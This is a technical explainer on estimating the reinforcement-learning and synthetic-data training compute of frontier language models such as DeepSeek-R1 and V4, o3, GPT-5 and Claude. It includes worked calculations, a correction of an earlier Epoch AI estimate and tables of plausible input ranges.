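It's unclear which training stages are covered by the figure for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model card gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the training run in a section on pretraining, which suggests that RL is extra. At 40% utilisation in an 8-bit format, those hours amount to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. But gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining would have needed nearly 200 trillion tokens to use that much compute, compared with the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for its largest V4 model. OpenAI may have trained on that much text, but the chips may also have run less efficiently than assumed, or the hours may include RL. An analyst who adds an RL estimate could therefore be counting RL twice.

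Denain and Wu report that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that publish most of their models, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they prepared to go public. Those figures cover each company as a whole, so they don't show how much RL compute went into a particular model.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to calculate pretraining compute. The larger of the two models, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

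6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times V3's pretraining compute and 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A post-training stage 3.1% as large as pretraining would put the model over the threshold, and the attention compute that the rule leaves out could too. Since the European Commission accepts estimates that are up to 30% off, nobody can tell from this calculation alone which side of the threshold V4-Pro is on.

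DeepSeek's method makes the missing post-training compute hard to estimate. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist started from the base model and went through fine-tuning and then RL. DeepSeek then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. The combined model writes its own answers, and training brings its predictions closer to those a specialist would make for the same text.

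An estimate for V4 therefore has to add up the RL compute of all the specialists. If there were four and each used 5% as much compute as pretraining, the total would be 20% of pretraining compute, and an analyst who assumed a single RL run would miss three-quarters of the RL compute.

Distillation adds more compute. For each token, the student uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate it and 6 to train on it, and a teacher of the same size uses another 2 to compute its own prediction. With one teacher per answer, the total is about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token. A trillion tokens of distillation would then take 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of V4-Pro's pretraining, and about 600 billion tokens would cross the EU threshold.

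Figures from earlier DeepSeek models are of little use for estimating the compute V4-Pro needs for long rollouts. V4-Pro was designed for texts of up to a million tokens, and at that length it needs only 27% as much compute per token as its predecessor, V3.2, despite having more active parameters.

It isn't clear whether EU rules count the compute used to train the specialists. The guidelines let a provider leave out the training of a teacher model, and each specialist served as a teacher. On that reading, DeepSeek could leave out all the specialists' RL, while a company that applied the same RL directly to its released model would have to count it. But the guidelines also treat a large pretraining run and everything the same provider builds on it as one model, which would make the specialists earlier stages of V4 rather than separate teachers.

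Comparisons between models should count the specialists' training as part of the final training run. DeepSeek did its RL in parallel on several copies of the base model, while other developers do it on one. Leaving out the specialists' training would make V4 look as if it had almost no RL.

DeepSeek's V4 model card discloses less about compute than the V3 report, which gave chip-hours for each training stage. The card lists V4's architecture, parameter counts, licence and types of data, but no FLOP, chip-hours or cost. It describes what it calls the optimisation training phase as training on question-and-answer pairs and doesn't mention RL, although V4 had an RL stage. The comparison with V3 isn't quite fair, because a model card is usually shorter than a technical report.

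### OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, it showed a chart plotting scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 has ten times the compute of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured.

Epoch AI thinks the chart's compute axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores around 25% on AIME, and a model with so little total compute would probably do very badly on that test. If o3 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, the early o1 would have taken 5 × 10^21, less than a six-hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. A total-compute axis would also mean that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 and stopped pretraining most of them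 far too early.

Another reason to doubt that the axis shows total compute is that o1 and o3 reportedly share a base model. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, OpenAI built both of them, and the GPT-5 series, on GPT-4o. If so, o3 could have ten times the total compute of o1 only if its RL took at least nine times as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI estimated far less than that. In a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, it put the training of the o-series models at 1% to 30% of the compute behind their base models, which it presumed to be GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

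The chart is still useful, but the tenfold increase applies only to RL. The effect on total compute depends on how much RL o1 had to begin with. If *s* is o1's RL compute as a share of pretraining, and o3 has the same base, then o3's total is (1 + 10*s*) / (1 + *s*) times o1's:

| o1's RL share | o3's RL share | o3's total compute relative to o1's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 3% | 30% | 1.26 |
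| 20% | 200% | 2.5 |

The middle row puts o3 at the top of Epoch AI's range. The last row assumes that o1 had the same RL share that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, which has similar benchmark scores. Someone who read the chart as showing total compute and multiplied o1's total by ten would overestimate o3's total by a factor of four to nine.

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on RL was still small "for all players" and that increasing it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, $1 million buys about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the estimate for R1. But Epoch AI isn't sure whether Amodei had particular models in mind, and his view of other companies' spending was presumably a guess informed by Anthropic's own.

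These estimates are for reasoning models. Outsiders know even less about the post-training of OpenAI's other releases from that period. For updates to GPT-4o, such as its image generator, Epoch AI used a range of 1% to 100% of the base model's compute.

### GPT-5, Grok 4 and Cursor's models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until shortly before GPT-5's release, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New RL techniques made post-training much more productive, so OpenAI could get better results from a smaller model.

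In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a company using the old approach might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark. Post-training rises from 1% of pretraining to 10%, although the company spends no more on it. A rising ratio can therefore reflect less pretraining rather than more RL.

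Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5 allows RL compute to be anywhere from 10% to 200% of pretraining compute. Uncertainty about RL alone therefore changes the total by a factor of 2.7, from 1.1 to 3 times pretraining. Pretraining compute is also uncertain. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 uses the GPT-4o base, and that base took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, then GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, barely above the EU's threshold, to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's.

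xAI's statements about Grok 4 are more specific, since they compare RL directly with pretraining. But the slide's unlabelled axis could show either FLOP or chip-hours. If it shows chip-hours, the RL share in FLOP would be only 40% at the utilisation rates used as an example earlier.

Cursor is the only developer in the table to give a percentage of total compute. The chart on its Composer page has separate parts for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training. This suggests the 15% left for the base covers all of Moonshot's work, including the original K2 model. If so, 570% is the right ratio of Cursor's training compute to Moonshot's, although some of Cursor's part is continued pretraining.

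Composer 1.5, an earlier Cursor model, may have used more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain its base model. This claim comes from the blog of Digital Applied, a marketing agency, which also says that Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold from Composer 1 on the same base. If nearly all of the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. The blog is a weak source, but the claim is consistent with the shares Cursor has given for later models.

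### Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses to train Claude. According to IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

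McCandlish used the word "most", but backslashN's post paraphrases the statement as being about Anthropic's frontier models, which could suggest that the largest ones are under the ceiling too. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who also writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, quotes McCandlish's wording and points out that it allows exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. Some of the other Opus models are likely to be below that level.

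The statement gives a ceiling for the sum of pretraining and post-training but no split between them. It implies a limit on the RL share only if someone can estimate pretraining separately. For a model under the ceiling,

RL share < (10^26 / pretraining compute) − 1.

If pretraining took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, RL took less than that. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter. The usual rule then gives about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, so RL used at most 37% as much compute as pretraining. But this limit depends heavily on Nesov's numbers, which are themselves an attempt to fit the ceiling.

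The statement also shows that outside estimates can be far off. Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 models. For any of them under the ceiling, that guess for pretraining alone was more than three times the true total, including post-training. Part of the error may come from Nesov's assumption that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format, in which chips do more operations per hour. Nesov now thinks a 16-bit format is more likely.

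Neither account of the statement indicates whether it covers synthetic data or the training of a teacher model. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the pretrained model behind Mythos 5. If it did, the compute used for Mythos 5 helped to make Opus 4.8 but would probably not be counted in Opus 4.8's total. The ceiling is also not directly comparable with V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which covers pretraining only.

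Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家. It had described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation when it backed California's SB 53, but McCandlish argued that 10^26 could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than most developers and so has more models between the two thresholds. If so, the lower threshold might affect it more than most.

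Anthropic and OpenAI have recently disclosed more about pretraining than about RL. On the day of McCandlish's statement, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had done the same for OpenAI's models in November, and proposed that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set limits on how fast they advance. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. If o1 and o3 have the same base model, their pretraining loss is identical however much RL OpenAI added to o3.

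Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its computing resources. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report three things, including compute allocation. For one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and research done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These categories describe what the work was for and who did it, so RL could fall into either or neither, and the percentages can't be converted into an RL share.

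### The forecast that RL compute would catch up

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would probably reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026 if it kept growing as it had from o1 to o3. Epoch AI assumed that RL compute started near DeepSeek-R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months. After reaching that scale, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI then estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

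R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the largest training runs took over 10^26, so RL compute had to grow about 170-fold to reach that level. Because the largest runs were also growing fourfold a year, catching up would take about 8 months at the fast end of the range for RL growth and 15 months at the slow end. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, RL compute would catch up between September 2025 and April 2026.

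Grok 4's RL stage may already have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated that the model cost around $500 million to train, which would buy about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP. The RL figure assumes that half of this compute went to RL, as xAI's slide suggests. The conversion is rough because xAI used different chips and may have paid a different price for them.

Composer 2.5 fits only part of the forecast, which was about the amount of RL compute rather than its share of the total. Cursor used far more compute on its own training than Moonshot had used on the base model, but the base was small by frontier standards. If the base took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of the largest runs.

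Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP in total, so their RL compute fell short of the forecast, which had RL alone passing 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. RL could still be a large share of their compute. For example, a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each of pretraining and RL would stay under 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5's RL compute is estimated at 10% to 200% of its pretraining compute, a range too wide to show whether OpenAI's RL compute had matched pretraining by August 2025.

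The growth rate was the weakest part of the forecast, because it came from a single pair of models. Epoch AI itself said growth might slow sooner if developers ran short of suitable problems for RL, or if they needed a lot of compute for experiments to find out which problems and reward models work.

Total compute for the best models also grew more slowly than expected. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models had used less than three times its training compute, because companies with limited compute put it into RL instead of larger pretraining runs. RL could therefore catch up with pretraining at a lower level of compute than the forecast assumed.

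The RL share of training compute may not keep rising. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after GPT-5, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed the problems that held back its pretraining. If pretraining compute grows faster than RL compute, the RL share will fall even as RL compute increases, so a share estimated for a 2025 model may be too high for its successor.

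## Estimating reinforcement-learning compute from a technical report

Developers that don't publish their RL compute sometimes publish the settings of the RL run, which can be multiplied together to estimate it. An error in any setting throws the estimate off by the same factor. Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of RL for DeepSeek-R1 used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, but it took two of the settings from an older model. DeepSeek's later disclosures imply that the estimate was roughly 30 to 100 times too high.

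### The cost of one step

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each step, the model writes a group of rollouts for every question in a batch, and the update favours the rollouts that score above their group's average. The cost of the whole run is:

RL compute ≈ steps × questions per step × rollouts per question × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

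The token count should include the prompt. R1's maths questions average only 122 tokens, so they add little to the total, but a coding agent also reads files and command output, which can add many more.

The last factor is the usual 6 (2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass) if the analyst treats writing the rollout as the forward pass. In practice, one program usually generates the rollouts and another runs the finished text through the model again before the backward pass, which brings the factor to 8. Many developers also run a reference copy of the model, which they use to keep training from changing the model too fast. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds 2 for that copy:

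| Work done on each token | FLOP per active parameter |
|---|---|
| Generating the rollout | 2 |
| Running the reference copy | 2 |
| Forward pass of the update | 2 |
| Backward pass of the update | 4 |
| Total | 10, or 8 without a reference copy |

That paper trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Each step used 256 puzzles and 8 rollouts per puzzle, with at most 3,072 tokens per response. Ignoring the short prompts, one step therefore involved up to 6.3 million tokens, and for the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, it took up to

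6.3 million × 1.03 billion × 10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP.

None of these factors includes attention. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, adds 4 × layers × width × text length to the FLOP for each generated token, and three times as much for each training token. Width is the number of attention heads times the size of each head. The largest chess model has 32 layers and a width of 3,072 (24 heads of size 128), so attention over 3,072 tokens would add about 59% to the FLOP needed to generate a token.

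### The January 2025 estimate for R1

Ege Erdil made the R1 estimate for Epoch AI in January 2025, soon after the model's release. It covers the RL that produced R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with RL directly from V3's base, without fine-tuning it first. The inputs were 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 rollouts per question and 4,000 tokens per rollout:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 ≈ 524 million rollouts

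524 million × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Erdil gives the result as 6.1 × 10^23, which is 19% of V3's pretraining compute.

Erdil's factor of 8 was calculated differently from the 8 in the table. Erdil started from 6, counting generation as the forward pass, then doubled the compute for generation from 2 to 4 because V3's attention is unusually compute-intensive. The doubling is a little high for a typical rollout. Attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model when about 5,000 tokens precede the current one, but in a 4,000-token rollout an average of only 2,000 do, so the figure for generation is about 2.8. In a 30,000-token rollout, it would be about 8. Since rollout lengths vary so much, 4 is a reasonable average.

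The estimate omits the second forward pass and the reference copy, both of which DeepSeek's system appears to use. Including them raises the factor from 8 to 12, so the estimate would have been too low if the other inputs had been right.

Erdil took the number of steps and the average length from charts in the first version of the R1 paper. That version didn't give the number of questions or rollouts, so Erdil used the figures from *DeepSeekMath*, which describes a 7-billion-parameter model. Erdil called this the biggest source of uncertainty and suggested that the number of questions might be 512, which would halve the result.

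Erdil also checked whether the estimate was plausible. Generating 8,000 rollouts of 4,000 tokens one after another, at the 50 tokens per second at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, would take seven to eight days. At DeepSeek's prices for V3, the 2 trillion tokens would cost between $600,000 and $2.2 million, in line with Erdil's estimate of roughly $1 million for the RL phase. But neither check could have revealed a wrong batch size, because the duration doesn't depend on how many rollouts run in parallel and the price check reuses the same 2 trillion tokens.

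### DeepSeek's later figures

DeepSeek published its reinforcement-learning settings for R1-Zero in September 2025. The *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the same numbers.

| Input | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figure | Estimate divided by DeepSeek's figure |
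|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.77 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 | Shown only in a chart | – |

Erdil's largest error was in the number of questions per step, and it may have come from misreading *DeepSeekMath*. That paper reports 64 outputs per question and a "training batch size" of 1,024, without specifying whether the batch size counts questions or outputs. The R1 paper uses the same phrase to count outputs, where 32 questions with 16 outputs each make a batch of 512. If *DeepSeekMath* counts the same way, its batch had 16 questions, and the borrowed settings would have given 1,024 rollouts per step, twice the true figure for R1-Zero, instead of 65,536. Erdil's alternative guess of 512 matched the true batch size, but Erdil used it as the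 number of questions.

DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update with each batch. A "step" in the paper is a single update, so the 10,400 steps used 10,400 × 512, or about 5.3 million, rollouts. Multiplying 10,400 by 8,192 would give 85 million, which is 16 times too many.

The number of passes over the data provides a rough check on the estimate's inputs. At 32 questions per step, R1-Zero was trained on about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. DeepSeek doesn't explain the difference. Still, Erdil's inputs would imply more than 100 passes over those 80,000 questions.

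The average length of the rollouts is uncertain. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer. Erdil's average of 4,000 tokens doesn't cover that last part of the run. The supplement, also titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the lengths of the examples that DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1, which are a rough substitute. They average 5,355 tokens, with about 6,100 for maths and 7,400 for code. DeepSeek removed wrong and messy answers from this set, so its lengths may differ from those in RL.

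| Assumptions | Tokens | RL compute of R1-Zero | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens per rollout, factor of 8 | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.2% |
| 5,355 tokens per rollout, factor of 12 | 29 billion | 1.27 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.4% |
| 8,000 tokens per rollout, factor of 12 | 43 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% |

The first row uses Erdil's length and factor, and its estimate is 98 times lower than the original. The middle row is the best guess, at about 50 times lower. The last row is still more than 30 times lower.

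The correction also affects Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which used the 6 × 10^23 FLOP estimate as a baseline for OpenAI's o1 and to forecast that RL would catch up with the largest training runs. If the forecast started from 1.27 × 10^22 FLOP with the same growth rates, RL would take 14 to 26 months to catch up rather than 8 to 15.

### R1-Zero's compute and R1's compute

The supplement gives the chip-hours as well:

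| Work | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of V3's total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

These figures are consistent with the durations DeepSeek reports. It used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, or 101,376 chip-hours, and for roughly 80 hours on R1, or 40,960 chip-hours. The supplement describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", although four days would be 96 hours.

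The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of making the model as $300,000. The article adds that DeepSeek spent roughly $6 million on the base model, so the $300,000 covers about 5% of the hours needed to train R1 from scratch.

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, not from R1-Zero's parameters. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples, some of which came from R1-Zero, and ran RL on the result. It then fine-tuned the base model again, on about 800,000 examples, and ran a second RL stage. If the final training run includes only the steps that produced R1's parameters, R1's post-training took 41,000 hours, and R1-Zero's 101,000 hours count separately, as synthetic-data compute. Adding R1-Zero's RL compute to V3's pretraining compute gives the total for R1-Zero, not R1.

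DeepSeek doesn't give the number of steps in R1's first RL stage, but R1's total training time can be used to estimate an upper limit. At R1-Zero's pace of about 53 steps an hour, R1's 80 hours of training would allow about 4,200 steps. The second RL stage took 1,700, which leaves at most 2,500 for the first if the pace was the same, and fewer after subtracting the time spent on fine-tuning. Erdil had suggested doubling the estimate for R1-Zero to cover R1's own RL, as a conservative assumption, but all of R1's training after V3 used only 41% as many chip-hours as R1-Zero.

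Fine-tuning compute is easier to calculate. The fine-tuning set has 804,745 examples and about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with Erdil's estimate of 6.4 billion. Two to three passes over the set take 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining compute. If the rest of R1's training ran as efficiently as R1-Zero's, all the work in the table took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of V3's pretraining compute.

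### Why the chip-hour share is larger

R1-Zero took 3.8% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining but only about 0.4% as many FLOP. Each chip processed about 1,540 tokens per second in pretraining and, under the middle assumptions above, about 78 in RL. Each RL token takes 12 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, so the chips did arithmetic about a tenth as fast as in pretraining.

Part of the reason is that chips have to wait for data from memory during generation. Rollouts also differ greatly in length, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the rest. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates came from 650 rounds of generation, so each round, including its 16 updates, lasted about 18 minutes on average. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout that reached the original limit of 32,768 tokens would take about 11 minutes. DeepSeek sped up generation by having the model draft several tokens ahead and then check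 them together, but it doesn't report how much time that saved.

DeepSeek also used the same chips for generation, scoring and training in turn. After each phase, its software moved the model out of the chips' memory to make room for the next phase. Scoring code and maths answers can also be slow, but it didn't need chip memory, so DeepSeek ran it alongside the other work.

Response lengths can vary widely, even on smaller models. *RollPacker* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter model and reported that three-quarters of the responses were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. Generating rollouts took about 70% of the time in each step, scoring them took 5–13%, and updating the model took 21–23%. In *APRIL* (2025), more than half of the rollouts ended within a few thousand tokens, but some came close to the limit of 32,768.

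A few long rollouts can take up much of the generation time. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a typical run of 256 rollouts on 16 chips. The last eight or fewer to finish, each longer than 40,000 tokens, accounted for 30–80% of the generation time and left at least half of the chips idle. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that chips spent about half their time waiting for the slowest worker in one training run of a 32-billion-parameter model. All four papers present software that reduces this waiting, which is a reason to test workloads where it is severe.

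Better software can greatly reduce the chip-hours of an RL run without a similar change in what the model learns. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that its system cut the time per step by 22%, from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds, in a test with a 16,000-token limit. Part of the saving came from ending some rollouts early, which also reduces FLOP.

Agents add another kind of delay, because they wait for programs to run or websites to respond. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek had not used large-scale RL much for software engineering because evaluations took a long time. The developer Reflection did use it for its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), half of the rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. In about one in five steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

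Reflection used asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the model updates, because waiting for every rollout would have left most of its chips idle. A long rollout can start with one version of the model and finish with a later one. Asynchronous training keeps chips busier, so R1-Zero's utilisation is a poor guide to that of newer systems. Operations are also harder to count because Reflection discards rollouts that pass a deadline. If a developer discards half the tokens it generates, generation takes 4 FLOP per parameter for each token used in training instead of 2, and the combined factor for generation and training rises from 8 to 10.

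### Choosing a utilisation rate

Analysts need a utilisation rate to convert chip-hours into FLOP or FLOP into dollars. Denain and Wu give 5–20% for RL in their main text, but the simulation in their appendix uses a distribution with a 10th percentile of 1% and a 90th percentile of 10%. The table shows what each rate implies for R1-Zero, using Denain and Wu's 16-bit peak speed for the H800, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

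| RL utilisation | FLOP, starting from 101,000 chip-hours | Share of V3's pretraining | Chip-hours, starting from 1.27 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 × 10^21 | 0.1% | 360,000 |
| 5% | 1.8 × 10^22 | 0.5% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^22 | 1.1% | 36,000 |
| 20% | 7.2 × 10^22 | 2.2% | 18,000 |

The appendix's utilisation range fits R1-Zero better than the main text's. DeepSeek reports 101,000 chip-hours. Applied to the operation count, the main-text range gives 18,000 to 71,000 chip-hours, and the appendix range gives 36,000 to 360,000. The operation count and the reported hours together imply a utilisation of about 3.5%, or 1.7% with the shorter rollouts and 5.2% with the longer ones. The geometric midpoint is 3.2% for the appendix range and 10% for the main-text range, so the choice of range changes the estimate for an RL run about threefold.

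The measurements in *RollPacker* suggest somewhat higher utilisation. If updates take 22% of the time and run at 15–35% utilisation, and generation adds a third as much arithmetic as the updates, the whole step averages 4–10%. This estimate ignores scoring and assumes that updates are as efficient as pretraining, which is probably optimistic. For a system like R1-Zero's, 2–10% is therefore a reasonable range. Asynchronous training may justify up to 20%, but there is little published evidence on whole systems.

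Erdil considered a utilisation of around 5% unrealistic for RL, but R1-Zero's was probably lower, at about 2% of the 8-bit peak speed that Erdil used. Overestimating utilisation partly offset the error in the batch size. Erdil's operation count was about 50 times too high and the assumed utilisation about 10 times too high, so the estimated cost of $1 million was only about five times DeepSeek's $202,000. A roughly correct dollar figure is therefore weak evidence that the FLOP count behind it is right.

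Utilisation matters even more when a developer gives RL as a share of chip-hours. If RL takes as many chip-hours as pretraining, and pretraining runs at 25% utilisation, RL accounts for 44% of their combined FLOP at 20% utilisation but only 4% at 1%. The same problem affects runs with only a chip-hour figure. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra. At R1-Zero's 3.5%, that RL would come to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ninth of Epoch AI's figure.

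Published utilisation rates for RL often leave out the rollouts. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that the rate reported by verl, a widely used RL program, covers only the updates, not generation or the reference copy. With a factor of 10, FLOP calculated from that rate would be 60% of the total. Applying the rate to all the chip-hours of a run would instead overestimate the total, because updates use chips more efficiently than generation does. *ThunderSync* (2026) counts the time that training chips spend waiting for rollouts, but leaves out both the arithmetic and the chips used for generation. For some chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides by computation time alone, so idle time doesn't lower the rate.

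### Inputs to look for

The ranges below come mostly from the runs described so far. They are starting points for estimating a number that a report leaves out, and a new model may fall outside them.

| Input | Plausible range if missing | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 to 10,000 | Counting rounds of generation as updates, or the reverse |
| Rollouts per step | 256 to 2,048 | Reading a batch size in rollouts as a number of questions |
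| Tokens per rollout, maths and short coding problems | 4,000 to 10,000 | Using the maximum length as the average |
| Tokens per rollout, agents | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Leaving out text that the agent reads |
| Active parameters | Usually published for open-weight models | Using total parameters for a mixture of experts |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 to 12; about 16 with a large reward model and value function | Counting only updates |
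| Utilisation at 16-bit peak speed | 2–10%; up to 20% for asynchronous training | Using a rate that covers only the updates |

The estimate depends most on the number of steps and the number of rollouts per step. If a report gives neither of these, nor the rollout length, the ranges for maths and short coding problems allow a 2,000-fold difference in tokens, and the estimate is almost worthless. If it gives the number of steps and rollouts per step, the remaining uncertainty for these problems is a factor of about four. The uncertainty is larger for agents because their rollouts vary more in length.

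The average rollout length in one part of a run may not hold for the rest. Reflection changed Beam's mix of tasks five times during training, and rollout lengths shifted most when it added longer agent tasks. For such runs, it's better to estimate the compute for each phase separately and add the results. The same applies to models with several RL stages or several specialists, such as DeepSeek-V4.

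When a report gives both settings and chip-hours, comparing them can reveal a wrong input. Dividing the FLOP estimated from the settings by the chip-seconds and the peak speed gives the implied utilisation, and a result far outside 1–20% suggests an error. Erdil's estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP would have required R1-Zero's chips to run at about 170% of their 16-bit peak speed, or 110% of the 8-bit peak that Erdil assumed.

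## Estimating the compute behind synthetic data

Most published compute figures leave out both RL and synthetic data. Producing synthetic data can take a negligible amount of compute or more than pretraining, depending mostly on the size of the generating model, how much it generates and how much of its output the developer discards.

Developers use models to prepare training material in five main ways:

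| Use | What the model does | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing web text for pretraining | Reads a document and rewrites it, for example as questions and answers | Volume, often hundreds of billions of tokens |
| Writing new documents | Writes a text from a short prompt or a source passage | Volume and the size of the generator |
| Producing reasoning traces for fine-tuning | Works through a problem at length | Attempts that the developer discards as wrong |
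| Building RL tasks | Designs a problem, a simulated environment and a way to score attempts | Model calls per task, including failed designs |
| Scoring and filtering | Reads text and grades it | Volume read, most of which the developer may reject |

### The cost of a dataset

A model that only reads or writes text does no backward pass, so it uses 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. The cost of a dataset is then:

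generation compute ≈ 2 × generator's active parameters × tokens processed ÷ fraction of output kept

The tokens processed are the text of the finished dataset plus whatever the generator read to write it. A rephrasing model reads the original document, which doubles the compute if the new version is about as long as the old one. The division accounts for discarded output, so it does not apply if a developer reports every token the generator handled, including the rejects.

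Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic and were generated from short prompts.

| Generator's active parameters | Generation compute if the developer keeps everything | Share of pretraining | Share if the developer keeps one token in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2% | 10% |
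| 400 billion | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 28% | 139% |

Dividing the formula by the usual rule for pretraining gives a shortcut:

generation ÷ pretraining ≈ ⅓ × (generator size ÷ model size) × (synthetic tokens ÷ pretraining tokens) ÷ fraction kept

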